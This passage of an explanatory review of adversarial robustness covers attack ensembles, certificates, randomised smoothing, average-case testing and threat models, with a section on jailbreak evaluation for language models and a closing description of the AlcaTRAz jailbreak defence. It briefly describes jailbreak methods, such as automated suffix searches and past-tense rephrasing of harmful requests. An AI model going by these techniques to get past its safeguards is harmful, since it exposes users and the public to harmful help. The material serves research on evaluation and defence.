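A stronger attack gives a lower robust accuracy for the same model. AutoAttack's L∞ figures were hard to improve on, which fits the small gain that Sheatsley and colleagues found for L∞ attacks. Its L2 figures were less reliable. For one ImageNet model, AutoAttack gave a robust accuracy of 20.3%, while the new ensemble gave 15.5%.

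The frontier is only the best result from one pool of attacks, so the true curve may be lower. Every attack in the pool uses gradients, and Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that the method is unsuitable for defences that obscure gradients.

The curves can also save time, because extra queries can only lower a defence's curve. If a new defence's curve after 4,000 queries is already below an old defence's curve after 12,000, it would still be below after the full 12,000, so the evaluator can stop early. This doesn't prove that the new defence is less robust, because a stronger attack might lower the old defence's curve below the new one's.

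### Certificates

Certificates come from three main methods, which differ in what they prove.

Exact verification searches the whole perturbation set and either finds an altered input that makes the system fail or proves that none exists, so the lower and upper bounds are equal. Zaro's search of the tree-based intrusion detectors was an example.

Neural networks are harder to verify. Many are built from units that pass a positive input through unchanged (on) and output zero for a negative one (off). If the verifier knew which units were on, the network would reduce to a simple linear formula. But if the attacker can switch 30 units on or off, there are up to $2^{30}$, or about a billion, combinations. Solvers can rule out many at once, but Carlini and colleagues note that even modestly sized networks are often too large for them.

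A faster method calculates the range of values that each part of the network could take. Suppose the attacker can set an input $x$ anywhere from 0.3 to 0.6, and the answer is correct as long as $3x$ is greater than $2x$. This is always true, because $x$ is positive. But a method that tracks the two quantities separately finds that $3x$ lies between 0.9 and 1.8 and $2x$ between 0.6 and 1.2. The ranges overlap, so it can't certify the answer. The overlap includes cases that can't happen, such as $3x$ being 0.9 while $2x$ is 1.2, which would require $x$ to be both 0.3 and 0.6. Bounds like these never certify a vulnerable input, but they can fail to certify a safe one. They work best on networks trained to keep the ranges narrow.

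Randomised smoothing changes the system into a smoothed classifier, which adds random noise to many copies of the input, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer. If that answer wins by a large enough margin, a calculation from average-case testing guarantees that no change within a certain L2 distance can overturn it. The guarantee covers the smoothed classifier, not the original network, and holds with a chosen level of confidence, such as 99.9%, because the evaluator estimates the margin from a sample. Smoothing works with large networks, but it has to run the network many times for each input.

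A certificate shows only that the model's answer doesn't change, so evaluators also have to check that the answer is correct. It covers only the stated perturbation set, so if an image is certified against pixel noise, rotating it could still change the answer. Carlini and colleagues add that certificates apply to the particular inputs tested. If 45% of test images have certificates, a defender can expect roughly 45% of similar images to qualify, but can't know whether a particular new image does without running the method on it.

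In 2019, Carlini and colleagues noted that the best uncertified defences often appeared to be orders of magnitude more robust than certified ones. In 2025, Schwinn and colleagues still described a significant gap between the two bounds. Part of the gap may be real vulnerability that attacks have missed, and part may come from overly cautious proofs.

### Why language models are harder to test

Language models have no agreed perturbation set. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* why image classifiers have one. Replacing a photo of a cat with a photo of a dog changes the correct answer, which makes it an uninteresting attack, so researchers consider only small changes to the original photo. But a chatbot should never give harmful help, whatever the prompt, so any text could count as an attack, and the attacker has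 no original prompt to stay close to.

Some prompts that elicit harmful output shouldn't count as successful attacks. For example, a user who supplies harmful text and asks the model to repeat it learns nothing new. Researchers have no standard rule for excluding such cases.

Searching all possible text is also difficult. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about $10^{90}$ possible suffixes of 20 tokens. Gradients are less useful than for images, because an attacker can't change a word by a tiny amount. There is also no formula for harm. Automated attacks therefore often maximise something simpler, such as the probability that the reply begins by agreeing to help, even though such a reply can contain nothing harmful.

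As a result, the tests for weak attacks are much less useful. When an attack on an image classifier fails with no limit on how much it can change the image, the evaluator knows the attack is faulty. Schwinn and colleagues point out that automated attacks on language models already have no limit and still often fail, even on undefended models. Attacks have improved since then, but the search by Nasr and colleagues still failed in a quarter of cases on undefended GPT-5 Mini. An evaluator can't tell whether the model was safe in those cases or the search missed an attack that would have worked.

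The judge can distort the result too. If a defence filters replies with the same model that the evaluator uses to judge harm, it will block every reply the judge would have counted as a successful attack. The measured attack success rate will be 0%, even if harmful replies that the judge misclassifies as harmless still get through. Prompt injection is easier to score, because an evaluator can check whether the agent did what the attacker wanted, such as sending an email, but the attacker can still write any text.

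Robustness certificates have been little help for language models so far, because the models are very large and there is no agreed set of perturbations for a proof to cover. A successful attack proves that a failure exists, so evaluators usually have a lower bound on vulnerability but no useful upper bound.

Both groups of researchers recommend working on narrower problems that have clear answers. Schwinn and colleagues suggest training a model to withhold a secret key unless it receives a particular hidden input. The evaluator then knows that a successful attack exists, so if an automated attack fails, that attack is too weak. Success is also easy to check, because the model either reveals the key or doesn't.

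Schwinn and colleagues acknowledge that such tests could miss real weaknesses. For example, people discovered that rephrasing a harmful request in the past tense was enough to get past most leading models, and automated attacks had not revealed this.

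## What does average-case testing measure, and what does it miss?

In average-case testing, the evaluator draws changes to an input $x$ at random from a stated distribution $D$, rather than searching for changes that cause failures, and counts how often the classifier $f$ still gets the right answer. Average-case robustness, also called probabilistic robustness, is $1 - p(x)$, where $p(x)$ is the failure rate at $x$.

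(In this section, $\delta$ stands for the change and $d$ for the number of features.)

The choice of $D$ is a threat model in which the attacker draws a change at random and sends it without looking at the system. A different $D$ can give a very different result. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, tested an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier with three kinds of noise, each with a nominal size of 0.12 on a 0-to-1 pixel scale. Of the images it had originally classified correctly, the classifier still got 47% right under uniform noise, 31% under Gaussian noise and 30% under Laplace noise.

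Details that the evaluator never meant to vary can matter even more. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) tested an ImageNet model on images with heavy Gaussian noise. The model was 57% accurate when the noise was added directly, but 10% accurate on published copies of the noisy images, which had gone through JPEG compression that people can barely see. When the right distribution is unknown, *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) proposes a conservative estimate of the risk.

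### The gap for a linear classifier

A linear classifier computes a score $w \cdot x + b$ and chooses between two classes by the score's sign. Suppose the correct answer is the positive class and the score is $m$, the margin. A change $\delta$ moves the score by $w \cdot \delta$. For a given length, the score falls fastest when $\delta$ points directly against $w$, and it then falls by $\|w\|$ per unit of length. The nearest failure is therefore at distance

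$$r = \frac{m}{\|w\|}.$$

Now take a step of length 1 in a random direction. The squares of its $d$ components add up to 1, so each square averages $1/d$. Since a random direction favours no axis, the same is true of its component along $w$, which therefore has a typical size of $1/\sqrt{d}$. A random step of length $t$ moves the score by about $t\|w\|/\sqrt{d}$, so reaching the boundary takes a length of about

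$$t \approx \sqrt{d}\,\frac{m}{\|w\|} = \sqrt{d}\; r.$$

(Half of all random directions raise the score, and for those the attacker has to step the opposite way.)

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so random noise has to be about 55 times as long as the best attack. For a 224 by 224 colour image, the factor is about 390. The gap is wider under an L∞ limit. If all the weights are the same size, moving every pixel by $\epsilon$ in the right direction lowers the score by $\sqrt{3d}$ times as much as random changes drawn uniformly between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$ typically shift it. For CIFAR-10, this factor is 96.

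In *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) distinguished robustness to random noise from robustness to adversarial changes. In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved that the $\sqrt{d}$ factor also holds, up to constants, for nonlinear classifiers whose boundaries are nearly flat close to the input. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) extended the analysis to other kinds of noise in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform $\ell_p$ and Gaussian noise*.

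The 2016 paper also covers an attacker between these extremes, who can combine $k$ random directions in the most damaging way. This attacker needs a change about $\sqrt{d/k}$ times as long as the best attack. When $k$ is 1% of the number of features $d$, the change is only 10 times as long, and people may still not notice it. Fawzi and colleagues checked the formula on four image networks, and at 1% the average length needed was within 10% of the prediction. Even a little control over the direction makes an attacker much more dangerous than random noise.

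### Failure rates under Gaussian noise

Suppose $D$ adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every feature. The score of a linear classifier then varies with standard deviation $\sigma\|w\|$, and the classifier fails when the noise lowers the score by more than $m$. This happens with probability

$$p = \Phi\left(-\frac{m}{\sigma\|w\|}\right) = \Phi\left(-\frac{r}{\sigma}\right),$$

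where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$.

Ford and colleagues give an example with $\sigma = 0.1$ and a failure rate of 1%, which puts the nearest failure 0.23 away. With 3,072 features, a typical noise sample has length $0.1\sqrt{3072}$, or about 5.5. The classifier withstands 99% of random changes of about that length but fails under a chosen change less than a twentieth as long.

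Halving the noise to $\sigma = 0.05$ cuts the failure rate from 1% to about 2 in a million, but the nearest failure is still 0.23 away. A defender who reported only the lower rate would seem to have a far safer system, although the classifier is the same.

Ford and colleagues found that the linear formula predicted the distance to the nearest known failure fairly well for most test images, even though neural networks aren't linear. But it can overestimate that distance. For one picture of a panda, 0.1% of noise samples made an ImageNet model answer "miniature poodle", and the formula predicted such a mistake at a distance of 0.246. An attack aimed at that answer found one at 0.189, but an attack that accepted any wrong answer found a different mistake at 0.024, about a tenth of the predicted distance.

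A related theorem holds for every classifier, linear or not. If noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ causes failures at a rate $p$ below one half, then at least half of the noisy images are within $-\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$ of a failure. For example, if 1% of noisy images fail at $\sigma = 0.1$, at least half of them are within 0.23 of a failure. The theorem applies only to the noisy images, so the original image could be further from a failure.

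### Turning noise results into a guarantee

Randomised smoothing derives a worst-case guarantee from tests on random noise. The smoothed classifier returns the answer that the original classifier $f$ gives most often when Gaussian noise is added to the input. Earlier researchers had proved weaker guarantees for this classifier. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the strongest guarantee possible from the noise results alone.

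Suppose there are two classes and $f$ gives the top answer on a share $p_A$ of noisy copies. An attacker who moves the input by $\delta$ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies with it. Of all the classifiers that could have produced the same $p_A$, the one that loses the most votes is linear, with its boundary at right angles to $\delta$. Its share of votes for the top answer falls to

$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\|\delta\|}{\sigma}\right).$$

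The top answer keeps its majority as long as this is above one half, which is true whenever

$$\|\delta\| < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A).$$

For example, if $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p_A = 99\%$, no change shorter than 1.16 can alter the answer. The proof holds however $f$ works, so it applies to networks of any size. If $f$ is linear, smoothing leaves its answers unchanged and the formula gives exactly $m/\|w\|$.

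The guarantee comes with lower accuracy, because $f$ has to classify very noisy images. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers for 49% of images against changes of length 0.5, using a smoothed classifier with 67% ordinary accuracy. At length 3.0, they certified only 12%, and ordinary accuracy was 44%. Each image took 110 seconds to certify.

*PROVEN* (2018) adapts worst-case proof methods to show that a network will withstand random noise with high probability. Even when the permitted risk of failure is small, it can certify considerably larger amounts of noise than worst-case proofs can. But the certificate doesn't cover an attacker who chooses the change to the input.

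### What a limited number of draws can show

Evaluators usually estimate $p$ from a sample. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent draws is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper limit on the failure rate:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

An evaluator who sees no failures in n independent draws can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n, where the 3 approximates the natural logarithm of 20. With no failures in 1,000 draws, that bound is 0.3%. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 draws without a failure.

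*PRBench* draws 100 random changes per image. For one of its scores, an image counts as robust to 99% of changes if at most one draw fails. An image with a true failure rate of 3% would pass this test about 19% of the time. Averages over thousands of images are much more precise than these results for single images.

Smoothing has the same limitation. With 100,000 draws per image and 99.9% confidence, Cohen and colleagues could certify a distance of at most about $3.8\sigma$, even if every draw gave the same answer. In 2019, Stefan Webb and colleagues published a more efficient way to estimate very low failure rates, but Cohen and colleagues didn't use it because it seemed to lack formal high-probability guarantees.

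The $3/n$ rule does not bound the success rate of an attacker who searches. In the linear example with $\sigma = 0.05$, an evaluator would need about 600,000 draws to expect one failure. After 1,000 draws without a failure, the evaluator could correctly report a failure rate below 0.3%, but an attacker who knew $w$ could calculate a successful change directly.

### Tolerating a few failures

Robey and colleagues require only that $p(x)$ stay within a tolerance $\rho$. They argue that worst-case training gives up too much ordinary accuracy to protect against a few rare changes. Their training method samples several random changes to each image and minimises the average loss over the fraction $\rho$ of those changes with the highest loss.

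On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel, they report:

| Training | Accuracy without changes | Correct on at least 99% of random changes | Accuracy under projected gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.38% | 79.17% | 1.25% |
| Adversarial | 84.38% | 82.32% | 47.07% |
| Probabilistically robust | 93.82% | 88.55% | 0.71% |

The method gave the best result under random changes and lost almost no ordinary accuracy, but it did no better than ordinary training under attack. Lowering $\rho$ improved accuracy under attack but reduced ordinary accuracy.

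The theory in the same paper helps explain why a 1% tolerance gives so little protection. Robey and colleagues consider two classes with Gaussian data and changes drawn uniformly from a ball of radius $\epsilon$. The best linear classifier for tolerance $\rho$ is the same as the best defence against a worst-case attacker with a smaller budget $v_\rho$. This budget is the distance from the ball's centre to a flat cut that slices off a share $\rho$ of its volume. In high dimensions, nearly all of the volume is close to any flat cut through the centre, so for small $\rho$

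$$v_\rho \approx \frac{-\Phi^{-1}(\rho)}{\sqrt{d}}\,\epsilon.$$

With 3,072 features and a tolerance of $\rho = 1\%$, $v_\rho$ is only about 4% of $\epsilon$. The approximation fails for extremely small $\rho$. Protecting against half of the attacker's budget would require a tolerance below one in $10^{100}$, which is too small to check by sampling.

Robey and colleagues also prove that the loss of accuracy shrinks towards zero as the number of features grows, for any fixed tolerance above zero but not for zero tolerance. They present this as an advantage over worst-case training, and it is one if the changes are random. But the loss is so small because the requirement rules out only attacks that make very small changes.

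### Does adversarial training also help against random changes?

*PRBench* (November 2025) compares 13 training methods using 229 models and seven image datasets. The methods include ordinary training, six kinds of adversarial training, training on random noise, and Robey and colleagues' method. A hybrid called AT-PR looks for adversarial examples surrounded by large regions of other failures, so that training on them removes as much of the failing volume as possible.

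For one network on CIFAR-10, the results included:

| Training | Accuracy without changes | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Answers kept under uniform noise, 0.03 | Answers kept under uniform noise, 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 0.0% | 97.64% | 47.07% |
| Uniform noise | 94.17% | 0.0% | 99.12% | 70.48% |
| Robey and colleagues' method | 89.91% | 0.0% | 98.67% | 68.27% |
| Standard adversarial training | 83.83% | 46.34% | 99.63% | 94.85% |
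| AT-PR | 86.35% | 44.01% | 99.68% | 95.46% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that training against worst-case attacks generally also provides robustness to random changes, but that the reverse isn't true. They tentatively suggest that designers may have little practical need for separate methods aimed at random changes.

The comparison looks less favourable to adversarial training once the denominator is taken into account. The two noise columns cover only images that the model classified correctly before the noise. Multiplying by ordinary accuracy gives a rough figure for all images:

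| Training | Correct under noise of 0.03 | Correct under noise of 0.12 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.6% | 44.6% |
| Uniform noise | 93.3% | 66.4% |
| Standard adversarial training | 83.5% | 79.5% |

The adversarially trained model gets more images wrong than the ordinary one with the smaller noise, about the size used in training, and does better only when the noise is larger. A defender who expects light sensor noise and no attacker would be better off with the noise-trained model.

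Zhang and colleagues exclude images that the model consistently gets wrong from their denominator, and criticise Robey and colleagues' code for including them. They argue that a model isn't robust in any useful sense if it is consistently wrong about an image. But that is a reason to count the image as a failure, and leaving it out hides the mistake.

The benchmark also shows why models trained for average-case robustness need to be tested against strong worst-case attacks. Robey and colleagues' method had 33% accuracy against 20-step projected gradient descent but 0% against AutoAttack.

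### Probabilistic Adversarial Training

*Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, September 2026) presents a method that directly targets average-case robustness. Standard adversarial training searches for the most damaging change to each image. This method adds random noise at each step of the search to produce a varied sample of damaging changes. It then weights each example in proportion to $e^{-\beta L}$, where $L$ is the example's loss, so that the most extreme examples count for less.

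The paper justifies the method with a lower bound on average-case robustness, stated in terms of the divergence between two distributions. The terms of the bound simplify to

$$\Pr[\text{failure}] \le \frac{\text{average loss under random noise}}{\text{smallest loss that a failure can have}}.$$

If the classifier is wrong, it gives the correct class a probability of at most one half, so its loss is at least $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. An average loss of 0.07 would therefore guarantee a failure rate of no more than about 10%. Minimising the numerator of this fraction exactly would mean training on random noise. The practical method departs from the theory by using a very small $\beta$ (the paper suggests 0.001). At that value, an example with a loss of 5 gets only 0.5% less weight than one with a loss of 0, so the training stays close to adversarial training on noisy examples.

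On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 network, the results were:

| Training | Accuracy without changes | Accuracy under projected gradient descent | Answers kept under noise of 0.1 | Answers kept under noise of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 82.00% | 45.80% | 95.26% | 77.03% |
| MART (another form of adversarial training) | 78.56% | 51.30% | 94.26% | 78.29% |
| Probabilistic Adversarial Training | 82.44% | 32.53% | 95.53% | 80.62% |

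The new method had the best noise scores on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for both networks tested. It scored 0.3 points higher than standard adversarial training under the smaller noise and 3.6 points higher under the larger, but 13 points lower under attack. Zhang and colleagues consider this loss consistent with their aim, since they designed the method to focus less on extreme cases. Standard adversarial training is the better choice for a defender who expects an attacker to search for those cases.

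The evidence that the weighting itself helps is mixed. Removing it from the full method usually lowered the noise scores. Adding it to standard adversarial training raised them in most tests but lowered them on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18. The reported results don't show how much scores vary between training runs, which matters because the weights are nearly equal.

### Safety engineers and attackers

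Average-case measures are easiest to justify when nobody is choosing the changes to the input. Rain, glare and sensor noise affect a car's camera regardless of where its classifier is weak. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, argues that the probability of failure is more practical here than the existence of one, and discusses how to use it as evidence in a safety case for a whole system. Safety engineers routinely accept some remaining risk if it is low enough, so they need to know how often a failure will happen, which a worst-case test doesn't measure.

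Average-case tests can also reveal problems that attacks with small pixel changes miss. Ford and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 models on images with severely altered contrast. An adversarially trained model was 55.3% accurate, compared with 85.7% for an ordinary one. These tests also require much less computation, because the evaluator doesn't have to solve a hard search problem for every image.

Security researchers reply that an attacker doesn't draw from $D$, so a failure's probability under $D$ doesn't measure how often an attacker will cause it. Good average-case results therefore can't show that a system is secure. Average-case testing can still reveal that a system is insecure, because an attacker could make the same change as any permitted noise that causes a failure.

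Ford and colleagues recommend noise tests as a check on claimed defences. They tested several ImageNet defences that had appeared to work only because they obscured gradients, and none improved accuracy under Gaussian noise. The check isn't decisive, because one adversarially trained MNIST model became more robust to small attacks without getting any better at handling noise.

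## Should a defender assume that the attacker knows everything?

An average-case test corresponds to an attacker who knows nothing about the system. Most security researchers instead assume that the attacker knows everything except perhaps a key. Carlini and colleagues see no reason to study an attacker who is unaware of the defence. They regard stopping that attacker as a bare minimum, which doesn't suggest that the defence will stop anyone else.

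Assuming that the attacker knows everything is cautious, because attackers who know less can do no better with the same permitted changes. But it can lead a defender to reject a defence that needs few resources and would have stopped the real attackers, or to put effort into protection that no attacker tests.

### The order of moves

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) explain in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that the defender's task depends on who moves first. If attackers must choose a method before the defender builds the model, their inputs follow a fixed distribution, so the defender can collect samples and train a model to handle them. In practice, the defender usually deploys a model first and attackers then study it. If they tailor each input to the current model, the defender has no fixed distribution to learn from.

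Defenders can respond by changing the model, however. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) suggests retraining it regularly, so that attacks built for the old version may stop working. This helps if building an attack takes longer than the model stays in use. The paper mentions retraining every quarter but acknowledges that this is slow. Three months is a long time now that coding agents can break some defences without an expert's help.

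### Can the design stay secret?

Raff and colleagues argue that most companies don't need robust models, but their case studies include several systems whose designs outsiders learned. Cylance sold an antivirus program that anyone could install at home. Outsiders worked out which strings its whitelist trusted and added them to malicious files. Proofpoint's spam filter put information into the emails it processed, which let outsiders train a copy of the filter and build attacks on it. A face-recognition company exposed its code and training data through a badly configured web service.

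Attackers can also guess a lot about a model, since many image classifiers start from networks that anyone can download. *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2018) applies to machine learning the security rule that designs should not be secret. It points out that hiding a model's gradients achieves little against transfer attacks.

Most companies nevertheless give outsiders little access. For *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2024), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 271 people who worked with AI in industry. They recruited respondents between April and July 2023 through personal contacts, social media and online communities. Only 4.1% reported that outsiders could both obtain the model and send it inputs, as a white-box evasion attack requires. Another 34.6% reported the access needed for a black-box attack. A quarter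 reported that outsiders had no access to the training data, the model, its inputs or its outputs.

Grosse and colleagues also asked how many queries an outsider could make, and compared the answers with the needs of 11 published black-box attacks:

| Queries | Participants whose systems allowed this many | Attacks that needed this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
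| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | – |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | – |
| No answer | 19.1% | – |

They conclude that researchers are often too generous to the attacker, because most of the attacks needed between 100 and 1,000 queries and few systems had a limit in that range. But an attack that needs 500 queries also works on a system that allows 5,000. In total, 24.1% of participants allowed at least 1,000 queries, which is more than half of those who reported allowing any. So the researchers' query budgets are too generous for a typical system, but realistic for many of the systems that outsiders can query.

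The survey is also weak evidence that designs stay secret, because participants could report only the access they knew about. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that the real threat may be greater. Almost half of the participants fine-tuned models from third parties, so an attacker may be able to get a model closely related to one that the company keeps private. The amount of access did not correlate significantly with participants' knowledge of security, so companies may be restricting access for reasons other than security and could lift the restrictions without considering attacks. Grosse and colleagues advise against relying on query limits in a security assessment because a company can easily change them.

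### How common are the attacks?

It may not matter that most attackers know little, because one person who finds a working attack can sell it or give it to others, who can use it without understanding the defence.

Raff and colleagues reply that most companies will face so few of these attacks that a robust model would cost more than it saves. Their cost model compares an ordinary model of accuracy $a$ with a robust one whose accuracy is lower by $z$. A share $q$ of all inputs are attacks. An ordinary mistake costs $c_n$, and a mistake on an attacked input costs $c_a$. The expected costs per input are

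$$\text{ordinary model: } c_n(1-q)(1-a) + c_a q,$$

$$\text{robust model: } c_n(1-q)(1-a+z) + c_a q(1-a+z).$$

This assumes that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, and that the robust model gets attacked inputs wrong no more often than ordinary ones. If both kinds of mistake cost the same, the robust model is cheaper only when

$$z < aq.$$

For example, if the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, the robust model has to be at least 94.05% accurate. The formula leaves out the cost of training, which Raff and colleagues say can be 100 to 1,000 times higher for a robust model.

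Real robust models usually lose more accuracy than this. In Bunzel's comparison on CIFAR-10, the average loss was 7.6 points. With that loss, attacks would have to make up 8% of all inputs before a robust model's benefits outweighed its lost accuracy.

The result changes if attacks cost more than ordinary mistakes. If 1% of inputs are attacks and the robust model loses 7.6 points of accuracy, it has the lower total cost once a successful attack costs about nine times as much as an ordinary mistake. If the robust model also gets 26% of attacked inputs wrong, as the best CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench does, the threshold is about ten times. Raff and colleagues accept that the costs can differ by orders of magnitude. For example, a customer who gets a loan by mistake may pay it back, while a fraudster may have moved the money abroad. They recommend that banks, governments and companies whose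 models go into other companies' products take adversarial attacks seriously.

They also rate white-box evasion as "impractical" against an average company and black-box and grey-box evasion as "realistic". They base these ratings on their own judgement, not on measured attack rates. Their main argument is that someone with full access usually has easier options. For example, a person who could secretly alter a hospital's scans to change a diagnosis could alter the patient's record instead.

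The cost model treats the attack rate $q$ as fixed, but attackers have more reason to use an attack once they know it works. If someone shares a successful attack, a rate of 1% could rise quickly. Raff and colleagues suggest estimating this rate by carefully checking a random sample of predictions. This partly answers the objection that nobody can measure how well a secret protects a system. But an audit counts only past attacks, and can't show how many people have learned the design or when one of them will use it.

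A company can also reasonably decide that a robust model isn't worth the money and still test its ordinary model against a perfect-knowledge attacker. The test shows how much the company could lose if the model's design leaked.

### Who finds the flaws?

*Gaming security by obscurity* (2011) disputes Kerckhoffs's principle itself. If attackers may probe a system freely while the defender knows little about them, security looks like a game biased in the attackers' favour, and hiding the design might make it fairer.

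Park and Park (2026), in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, argue that secrecy also changes who examines a system. In their game-theoretic model, honest hackers report the flaws they find, while malicious ones exploit or sell them. Malicious hackers usually gain more from a flaw, and a closed system is harder to examine than an open one.

Suppose two equally skilled hackers, one honest and one malicious, can each choose to examine an open system or a closed one. Finding a flaw first is worth 10 to the honest hacker and 100 to the malicious one. Examining the open system is free, and examining the closed one costs 20. The honest hacker chooses the open system because examining the closed one would cost more than the flaw is worth to them. If the malicious hacker also examines the open system, each has an even chance of finding the flaw first, so the malicious hacker expects to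 gain 50. Examining the closed system without competition yields 100 − 20 = 80. The malicious hacker therefore chooses the closed system and finds its flaw.

If examining the closed system cost 60 instead, the malicious hacker would gain only 40 from it. Both hackers would then examine the open system, and secrecy would have worked. Park and Park prove that, under their assumptions, secrecy no longer works this way when there are enough hackers. Competition makes the open system less attractive, and some malicious hackers value a flaw enough to examine the closed system despite the higher cost. Malicious hackers are then more likely to be the first to break any given closed system than any given open one.

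This matters to a defender only if honest hackers' reports lead to repairs, and the model doesn't cover what happens after someone finds a flaw. Programmers can often patch a software bug, but there may be no good fix for a classifier's adversarial examples. Park and Park note that developers are already struggling to fix bugs as fast as AI tools find them. They expect this backlog to strengthen their result if it discourages honest hackers from looking. But the backlog could also weaken the case for openness, because reporting a flaw doesn't help if nobody fixes it.

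### Too much knowledge, too few changes

A threat model can overestimate what attackers know and underestimate what they can do. In a typical image test, the attacker knows every parameter of the model but can't change any pixel by more than 8/255. Gilmer and colleagues argue that many papers on defences impose such limits without describing a real attacker who would have to obey them.

Their example is someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match and wants to get past a system that recognises copyrighted video. The streamer probably doesn't have the system's parameters, but can crop the picture, add a large border or film a television screen. The viewers can see the changes and don't mind, as long as they can follow the fight. Gilmer and colleagues describe five kinds of limit on what an attacker may submit:

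- **Indistinguishable perturbation:** the attacker gets an input and may change it only in ways that people can't detect.
- **Content-preserving perturbation:** the attacker may make obvious changes to the input, as long as the content survives. The boxing stream belongs here.
- **Non-suspicious input:** the attacker may submit anything that looks or sounds genuine, such as a voicemail that secretly gives a command to a voice assistant.
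- **Content-constrained input:** the attacker may submit anything that contains the required content. Malware, for instance, still has to do its harm.
- **Unconstrained input:** the attacker may submit anything at all.

The limits on changes to text can be similarly loose. *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (Chai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) allows any change that preserves a harmful post's meaning, including completely rewriting a sentence.

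Carlini and colleagues agree that limits on the size of a change don't match real threats well. They defend these limits because they are precise enough to test, and because a system that fails against small changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers too. This second reason applies only when a system fails the test. A video recogniser could withstand every change of up to 8/255 by an attacker who knows all its parameters and still fail to recognise a boxing match when the video is cropped. Assuming that the attacker knows more doesn't make up for leaving out changes that real attackers use.

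### What may stay secret

Kerckhoffs's principle allows some secrecy. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) distinguishes between obscurity as a system's main protection, which the principle warns against, and obscurity as one measure among many.

A secret should also be easy to replace, and queries must not reveal it; these are Carlini and colleagues' two conditions. A new random draw for each input can meet both, even if attackers know the distribution it comes from. A fixed random vector added to every output fails the second condition, because an attacker can subtract the expected output from the observed one to recover the vector. A defence's mechanism fails the first, because replacing it means designing a new defence.

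Some designers have tried to base defences on a secret key. *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (2018) proposes a classifier and assumes that the attacker knows its architecture and the data and can see its outputs, but doesn't have the key. It doesn't consider an attacker who also has the key.

*Secure Detection of Image Manipulation by means of Random Feature Selection* (Chen, Tondi and colleagues, 2018) uses a random choice of features as the key. Its detector looks for signs that someone has edited a photo, using up to 686 statistics about differences between neighbouring pixels. When the detector used all 686, an attacker with full knowledge succeeded every time. The defender therefore trains the detector on a small random subset of them. The attacker knows the training data, the type of detector and the full list of features, but not which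 ones the defender picked.

With 20 features, the detector still caught nearly all edited photos when nobody attacked it. Chen and colleagues then tested it on photos altered to fool the 686-feature detector. Between 36% and 55% got through for one kind of edit, and between 29% and 59% for another, depending on how far past the detector's boundary the attacker had pushed them. The stronger attacks succeeded more than half the time, and still typically changed each pixel by less than one grey level out of 255. Chen and colleagues summarise the results as a fall in the attack's success rate from nearly 100% to under 40%, which describes the weaker attacks.

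There are about $10^{38}$ ways to choose 20 features from 686, roughly as many as there are 127-bit encryption keys, so an attacker has practically no chance of guessing the right subset. An almost correct guess at an encryption key usually reveals nothing, but here the attacker doesn't need the exact subset, because a photo altered to fool one detector often fools another that uses different features.

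An attacker who knows about the random selection can also prepare for many possible keys at once. The attacker draws $N$ random subsets, trains a detector on each, and attacks their average score,

$$\bar g(v) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i(v),$$

where $v$ is the list of features and $g_i$ is the score from the $i$th detector. Changes that help against only one subset have little effect on the average, so the attack favours changes that work against many.

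Chen and colleagues tried this with 50 and 100 detectors, letting the attacker alter the features directly. The attack improved with more detectors, but did no better overall than attacking the 686-feature detector, possibly because the two targets are similar. If a detector just added up weighted features, averaging over random subsets would give a scaled-down version of the full detector. Averaging worked much better against the random-resizing defence that Athalye and colleagues broke.

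The selection meets the first of Carlini and colleagues' conditions, because the defender can draw a new subset and retrain. It meets the second only if the attacker can't query the detector, as Chen and colleagues assume. An attacker with query access could change a few features at a time and see which ones affect the detector's answer. A defender who uses a secret like this should therefore report how well the defence works against an attacker who averages over the possible secrets, and against one who knows the secret.

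### A prompt filter and an output filter

*AlcaTRAz* (Reš, Kaška and colleagues, 2026) presents a jailbreak defence that inserts punctuation at chosen points in the user's prompt. This can disrupt a carefully worded jailbreak while leaving ordinary questions readable. The paper defines three attackers. A defence-unaware attacker doesn't know that the defence exists, a defence-aware one knows that some such defence is running, and a rule-aware one knows exactly which characters it inserts and where.

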